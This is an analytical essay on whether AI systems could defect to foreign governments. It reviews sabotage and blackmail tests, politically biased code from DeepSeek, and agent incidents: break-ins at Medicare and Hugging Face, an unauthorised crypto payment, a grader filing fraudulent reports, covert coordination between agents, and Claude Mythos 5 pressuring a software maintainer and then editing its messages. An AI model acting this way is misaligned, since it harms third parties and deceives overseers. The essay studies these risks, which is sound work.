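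Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting in a blackmail scenario. Over 500 runs, it concluded that the situation was real 21% of the time and a test 65% of the time. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests, which suggests that experiments may underestimate bad behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit the pattern. It raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs on the research project, and secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and four of the other eight. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but researchers have no standard correction they could apply to every model. What a model writes about its situation also may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

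Larger offers make this problem worse because they look more like tests. A rival company's request for blueprints is fairly ordinary, but a promise of 100,000 chips from Pyongyang is the kind of offer a safety researcher would invent. A model that refused because it suspected a test might also refuse a genuine offer from a government, at least until the government proved the offer was real.

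## What deployed systems have done

Besides staged offers, the evidence includes some deployed models that have harmed or inconvenienced real people and governments. The cases most likely to show an AI taking a country's side involve Chinese models that repeat their government's positions, American agents that broke into other people's computers, and the US government's disputes with Anthropic. In each case, we need to know whether an AI favoured a state and, if so, who decided that it should.

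### Chinese models and the party line

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the DeepSeek models echoed Communist Party narratives more often and gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to a set of politically sensitive questions.

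This result is expected under China's rules for public AI services, so the government and the company probably made the decision. However, the ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, and CAISI is part of a rival government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also lists the fast-growing use of Chinese models among its main points. A similar result from a tester in a neutral country would be more convincing.

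CAISI also gave the models malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. On average, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow these than the leading American models. That makes it an unreliable tool for Beijing, since it might follow instructions that any intelligence service had placed in a web page it was reading. These results predate DeepSeek V4. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found V4 more cost-efficient than the American model GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although it trails the leading American models in overall capability.

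A leaning would matter more if it affected a model's work as well as its opinions. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, looked for this in programming. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write 50 different programs, changing only an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as whether it was a financial institution in Tibet or a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this detail, including one that left it out, and ran each prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers.

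When the request gave no detail about the customer, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike reports this as a relative increase of almost 50%, which is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

The model gave 250 answers for each version of the detail, so about 48 programs were flawed in the baseline and 68 when the detail was Tibet. Chance could easily produce one gap of this size among 120 comparisons, but it is less likely to explain why Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all had significant effects. Another AI model graded the code, and its verdicts were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

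DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its written reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any other outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which made it behave badly in other ways. If so, the worse code for Tibetans was an unintended effect of DeepSeek's choice to teach the model that line. The model may instead do worse work for any group with a bad reputation. Islamic State was also on CrowdStrike's list, and equally poor code for it would suggest that Beijing's preferences weren't the main cause.

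Even deliberate sabotage would be a built-in loyalty rather than strategic defection, because the model would be serving its developer's own country.

CrowdStrike thinks other models may have similar weaknesses with different triggers, but its test wasn't well suited to finding them in American models. Lawfare reports that a Western model produced vulnerable code 16% of the time without the added details, close to DeepSeek's 19%. Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, but their developers had no reason to train them to refuse. A fairer test of American models would use customers the US government opposes, such as an Iranian ministry or a company under American sanctions. Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions is a partial American parallel, but it favoured the company's owner rather than a country.

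### Agents that broke the rules

The agents in the following cases were American models. Their developers or a government institute were testing or training them with weaker safeguards than public products have, but the agents reached real computers outside the tests.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw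 patients' records or kept its access.

An AI with no loyalty to any country could cause a dispute between two of them. The agent seems to have sought the data for its research, not for the United States. But the Australian government learned of the breach from the company responsible almost 12 weeks later, and would have had trouble establishing the motive by itself. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected American intelligence.

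*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page, mostly from May and June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked the agent. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Developers rely on models like this to catch misbehaviour, so a dishonest grader could help hide another AI's defection.

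The best-documented incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart and offline during many of its training runs and tests, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader required more. Many kept going, but this didn't improve their scores.

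This explanation doesn't involve helping a country, but some of the agents' behaviour resembles parts of the strategic-alignment argument. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others offered their skills in exchange for help. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. So AIs have already traded with and pressured one another without their developer's permission, as they do in the scenarios where they betray governments. These agents were trying to get test answers, though, and a foreign ally would have been little help with that.

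Finding out what agents were trying to do can take time. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an outside expert, as saying that the incident showed no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. A month later, OpenAI's fuller report said that some of its agents had tried to conceal their behaviour (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026).

The British test of Claude Mythos 5 also involved deception. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the code,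 Mythos 5 edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led it to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent sometimes did the same with correct instructions.

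*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. So if a model accepted a foreign government's offer and reasoned that the offer was fictional, investigators shouldn't treat that reasoning as proof of innocence.

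These cases are also relevant to whether an AI could contact a foreign government without its developer noticing. The table shows how long several incidents went unnoticed.

| Incident | The agents' task | What happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Break-in on 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Complete a test task | Unauthorised payment on 26 June | OpenAI, in September |
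| Hugging Face | Solve a security test | Main break-in from 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |
| British test | Solve a security challenge | Unsanctioned actions from 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July |

If an agent had written to a foreign ministry in June, its developer might therefore not have found out for two months. OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and testing, and it now monitors all of those runs for misalignment. These changes should make secret contact harder, at least during training and testing.

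### Why the lack of a known defection proves little

None of the agents described above tried to join another state. They decided on their own to break in, but they did so while pursuing tasks that people had given them. Strategic defection also requires the AI to serve a goal of its own.

Researchers could search for defections more systematically. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for exceeding instructions and for deception, and 25 cases involved both. Adding a third score for who benefited would make it easier to spot an agent that was helping a government.

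After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. A search like this could catch a model writing to a foreign ministry, but a model that had secretly changed sides would be an unreliable reviewer of its own transcripts.

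A clean record also means little if the models never had an opportunity to defect. The agents in these incidents received no convincing offers from a foreign government, so their records are almost no evidence of how often they would have accepted one. If 1,000 agents had independently received such offers and all refused, we could be about 95% confident that the acceptance rate was below 0.3%.

Even if agents refused a thousand times, the reason might be their limited abilities, which Jurkovic and colleagues thought were also the main reason for the low risk from Anthropic's models. A current agent might refuse a data centre because it can't plan far enough ahead to use one, while a much more capable AI with the same goals might accept. The incidents do show that agents will deceive people and break into systems to complete a task, and a more capable agent could presumably do both better.

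### Governments that want control of the model

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries.

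Anthropic sued, and the government's lawyers argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied that it could do so. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and the litigation continued.

The two sides disagreed about what a private company could forbid its government to do with a model. Neither side's argument depended on Claude having a view of its own or preferring another country. But the Pentagon's concern about reliability would also apply to a disloyal AI. A commander whose AI stops working in the middle of an operation has the same immediate problem whether the developer disabled it, its training made it refuse, or it made a deal with the enemy. Only the last would be strategic defection, and changing the contract wouldn't fix it.

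The government intervened more directly on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement, but an October 2026 article in Lawfare argued that the administration had a "de facto" licensing system.

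For 19 days, the US government used orders to a company to keep two American models from serving anyone outside their developer. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could easily choose its own side today. But like the AI facing replacement in the earlier example, an AI that expected such an order would have less to lose by looking for a partner abroad. Foreign governments that rely on American models also have reason to worry that Washington could cut them off, which might make some of them more willing to listen if an AI offered them a copy of itself.

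## Whether an AI is the kind of thing that chooses sides

When the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court, they treated Claude as something that one of them supplied and the other used. Many people think any AI should be seen this way. A fighter jet doesn't choose a country, and an air force that loses one to an enemy blames the pilot or the guards. If an AI is like a jet in this respect, it makes no sense to ask which country it would side with.

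### A tool that its owners control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is "an agent in determining its future". They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and think people can stop very capable systems from gaining much power. They propose ordinary engineering methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and using circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

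They also expect companies to weed out dangerous systems early. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would redesign it long before letting it make important decisions. This should catch a machine that takes its instructions too literally, but it might miss the AI in the letter case, which would pay for the paperclips until it had a reason not to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

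A foreign government could get around much of this defence. Whoever runs the AI sets its access limits and circuit breakers, so a copy in Pyongyang would have only the ones installed there. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because they think it needs deeper analysis, so they don't discuss the buyers that matter most here. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, as Shulman's AI would have to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, but changing someone's opinion is easier than getting a minister to hand over a data centre.

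After this summer's break-ins by AI agents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. But they think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and would prioritise control over alignment when spending extra money. Both measures would also make strategic defection harder, so someone who accepts the strategic-alignment argument can still support them.

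Kapoor and Narayanan have set out where their view of AI as a normal technology stops applying. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and colleagues including Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027* define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it will arrive that soon, because they think AI would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, making current judgements about what it can't do irrelevant.

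So this objection narrows the argument to AIs that are no longer tools in the ordinary sense. It is a reason to think such AIs are a long way off, but not that they would be unable to take a side. They may also arrive sooner than both groups thought. In November 2025 the groups agreed that AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to work alone for long periods, but a year later the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a week.

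### Many copies in many contexts

An AI that can work alone may still not be a single agent. A developer runs many copies of a model at once, each with its own instructions and history, and even a change of language can alter a model's answer about a war. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a 2026 essay by Archer with Nobel Suhendra, calls language models "plot extenders". On this account, a model continues whatever story its context has begun and can't question it. One copy might write to a foreign ministry because its context reads like a spy novel, and another, working from something like a staff manual, might report the letter.

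Sending the letter takes only one copy. If one copy in 10,000 would send it given the chance, and a million copies had the chance, about 100 letters would go out. Carrying out the deal is harder because every copy involved has to keep it secret. If 1,000 copies are involved, each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is about 37%. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, and if they always did, the chance would be 99.9%.

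Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined when AIs might act together. The report is mainly about whether an AI would behave well in training to gain power later. He put the chance of this at roughly 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods. In one of his examples, a future model called GPT-6 can hide a flaw in code, and its successor, GPT-8, could use that flaw to escape. If the two have different goals, GPT-6 needs a reason to expect GPT-8 to help it in return.

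Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that AIs could check each other's code for a binding promise. Carlsmith says the AI making the promise would have to be able to rewrite its own weights, and the other would have to understand those weights well enough to check them. The AIs would probably also have to hide this ability from humans. He finds the first two assumptions strong for AIs that are only somewhat better than people. In his example, GPT-8 may not exist yet when GPT-6 has to decide whether to help it, so GPT-6 would have to predict that GPT-8 will return the favour without being forced to. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could reach cooperation by reasoning in this case too, but Carlsmith calls this speculative.

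AIs that share a goal don't need a bargain to cooperate. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to a human's, and he considers this one of the more worrying possibilities. Copies of a single model are even more likely to agree, provided the goal is in their shared weights and not in one copy's instructions.

AI agents don't need to be much like people to coordinate, and some already have. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but it also reports that OpenAI's agents used an old wiki as a message board to work together.

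The objection therefore limits the argument to AIs whose goals stay the same when their context changes. It gives a foreign government another reason to be careful. The government would run the weights with new instructions, and if the original copy made the offer because of something in its context, the new copies might have no record of the promise.

### Who speaks for a country

Countries aren't single agents either. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America warns against seeing China as "a monolithic adversary" and describes its competing interests and plentiful internal debate. The United States is divided too. Anthropic, like the Biden administration, wanted tight limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which is closer to the Trump administration's view.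 An AI that offered to help either country would have to choose a person or group there to approach.

That person's interests may differ from the nation's. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need those citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did the work and the fighting, and the state taxed its output, the state would have less reason to care what its people wanted, even if the law stayed the same. An AI that helped a ruler in this way could leave most of the population worse off than if it had helped another country instead.

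In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the AI DeepCent-2 helps bring down the Chinese government in exchange for a share of space, caring about neither the Communist Party nor the people it rules. Whether this betrays or helps China depends on which of the two "China" refers to.

This objection mostly changes the argument's wording. The AI would side with whoever controls the resources it wants, rather than with a state. But this does affect how likely a deal is, because a general who expects to lose his post might accept an offer that a cabinet would refuse. He might also lose his post before he could keep his side of the deal. If he has a 10% chance of losing it each year and the data centres take four years to build, there is about a one-in-three chance that somebody else will be in charge when they open.

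### Allies for a while

An AI with goals unlike any human's would have no reason to care about borders. It might use a government for a few years and then drop it, which doesn't sound like taking its side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a version of this scenario from 2016, seven years before Shulman's interview. Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagined an AI that sent its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promised to help them dominate the world. The same paper says that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself above all the others, but an AI that had escaped control might take that position for itself.

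Human alliances can be just as temporary. Britain and the Soviet Union shared little beyond an enemy when they fought Germany together from 1941, and they were Cold War opponents within a few years of winning. Their alliance still made a great difference to Germany. Similarly, a country whose AI helped a rival for three years could lose a war in that time, whatever the AI did to the rival afterwards. This objection again changes the wording, because "worked with" describes what the AI did better than "was loyal to". But strategic defection does not require loyalty to the new partner.

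It is less clear that an AI with strange goals would bother choosing a side. Carlsmith notes that many people could use a billion dollars or the powers of a president, yet few start companies or run for office, because trying takes a lot of effort and usually fails. An AI that wanted only one paperclip would gain almost nothing from a foreign factory after making that paperclip. Carlsmith adds an exception that developers should worry about. If the AI can't make even one paperclip where it is, a risky plan may be its best option despite its modest goal.

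### AIs as one another's allies

An AI might care more about other AIs than about any country. American and Chinese developers train their models in similar ways, and if Carlsmith is right about how values form, the models could have more in common with each other than with either government. An AI might also feel loyal to AIs in general, as people do to their tribes. Carlsmith gives this second possibility less weight because it requires a very specific goal, whereas the usual argument that AIs would seek power applies to a wide range of goals. He also warns that comparing AIs to human tribes risks anthropomorphism, and that AIs trained differently could have motives that differ more than people's do.

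He thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to assume that all the AIs that matter would unite against humans. This may be the obvious strategy for AIs vastly more capable than people, but it is less obvious for slightly superhuman AIs in a world where people still own the data centres and power stations.

This objection comes closer to defeating the argument than the earlier ones. If AIs already control the computers and factories in both countries, they can give each other everything a government could, and may find each other easier to check. The choice between countries then hardly matters, as in the scenarios where the AIs divide up space. The choice still matters to an AI that lacks electricity and chips, because another AI can't supply them unless it has secretly taken control of them. The objection therefore limits the argument to that earlier stage, and if the stage is short, most of the important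 deals will be between AIs.

### Who gains from talk of defection

Some people distrust the subject because of who benefits from it. An article in Transformer makes this case about a related claim, that the United States is racing China to build AGI. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian safety bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic.

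A warning that AIs might defect could also give a government a reason to take control of its AI companies. It could support the case for racing faster too, since Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concludes that, because AI is unusual, the United States and the West must keep control of its direction.

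The strategic-alignment argument is inconvenient for people who want a race, because a country that builds a highly capable AI first may gain nothing if the AI is disloyal. The opposite view benefits companies that sell AI to armies, since they would like their customers to think of AI as an ordinary tool.

These are claims about motives, and they don't show whether the argument is correct. They matter when we have to take someone's word for something, as those officials did with Altman's account of China, but much less when we can check a premise ourselves. So this objection doesn't refute the argument or limit its scope.

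The Transformer article offers some evidence on whether a government would accept an AI's offer. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's compute. Officials who think of AI as something like electricity may not be desperate enough to take a dangerous deal. The article appeared before Xi and Trump discussed superintelligence in November, so Chinese officials' thinking may have changed.

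### If AIs only behave as if they had goals

Archer and Suhendra think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because such an AI would have to be clever enough to outwit everyone yet unable to see that carrying out its instructions literally was absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question the instructions. This is a good reply to stories about literal-minded machines, but a strategic defector could understand exactly what its developer wants and still act for something else. An AI that could question its instructions might also question why it should serve its developer or its developer's country.

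An AI could behave strategically even if it had no goals of its own. Some people argue that today's models, and perhaps later ones, can't have such goals, and they use chess engines as an example of skill without reflection. A chess engine doesn't want to win in any rich sense, but it will still take a queen that its opponent leaves undefended, and the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". Consciousness isn't necessary either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the AI experiences anything.

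The strategic-alignment argument depends more on how steady the behaviour is. An AI might work towards the same outcome in many different situations, or it might only continue the story it has been given. The table shows how an investigator could try to tell which of these an AI was doing after it began writing to a foreign government.

| What the investigator changes | If the behaviour is steady | If the AI is continuing a story |
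|---|---|---|
| Closes the secret channel | The AI looks for another | It may drop the plan |
| Has the developer offer more than the foreign government | It stays | It does whatever suits the character |
| Rewrites the context as dull office correspondence | It makes the same choice | It may never write at all |

If the AI's behaviour is steady, nearly all of the argument still holds. "The AI wants data centres" becomes "the AI reliably acts in ways that get it data centres", and the calculation of when it would benefit from changing sides is the same. But the language of treason and blame would no longer apply to the AI. It would apply to the people who built and ran it, if to anyone.

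If the AI is only continuing a story, there is much less reason to worry about defection. It could still send its weights abroad because its context happened to lead there, and the developer's loss would be just as real. But it would be unlikely to keep up a secret partnership for years, and the government that received the weights could give them a different story to continue. The transfer would therefore be closer to an accident than to defection. Limiting what each copy can access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would do a lot to prevent it, but offering the AI a better deal at home would do little.

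In an intermediate case, an AI might consistently gather resources without a settled purpose for them. Carlsmith observes that people often pursue power, or try to keep their options open, without a clear idea of what they want it for, and he thinks AIs might do the same. Such an AI might want a foreign data centre simply because it is a resource. A country that partnered with it would have trouble predicting its next request and couldn't learn much by asking, since the AI wouldn't know either.
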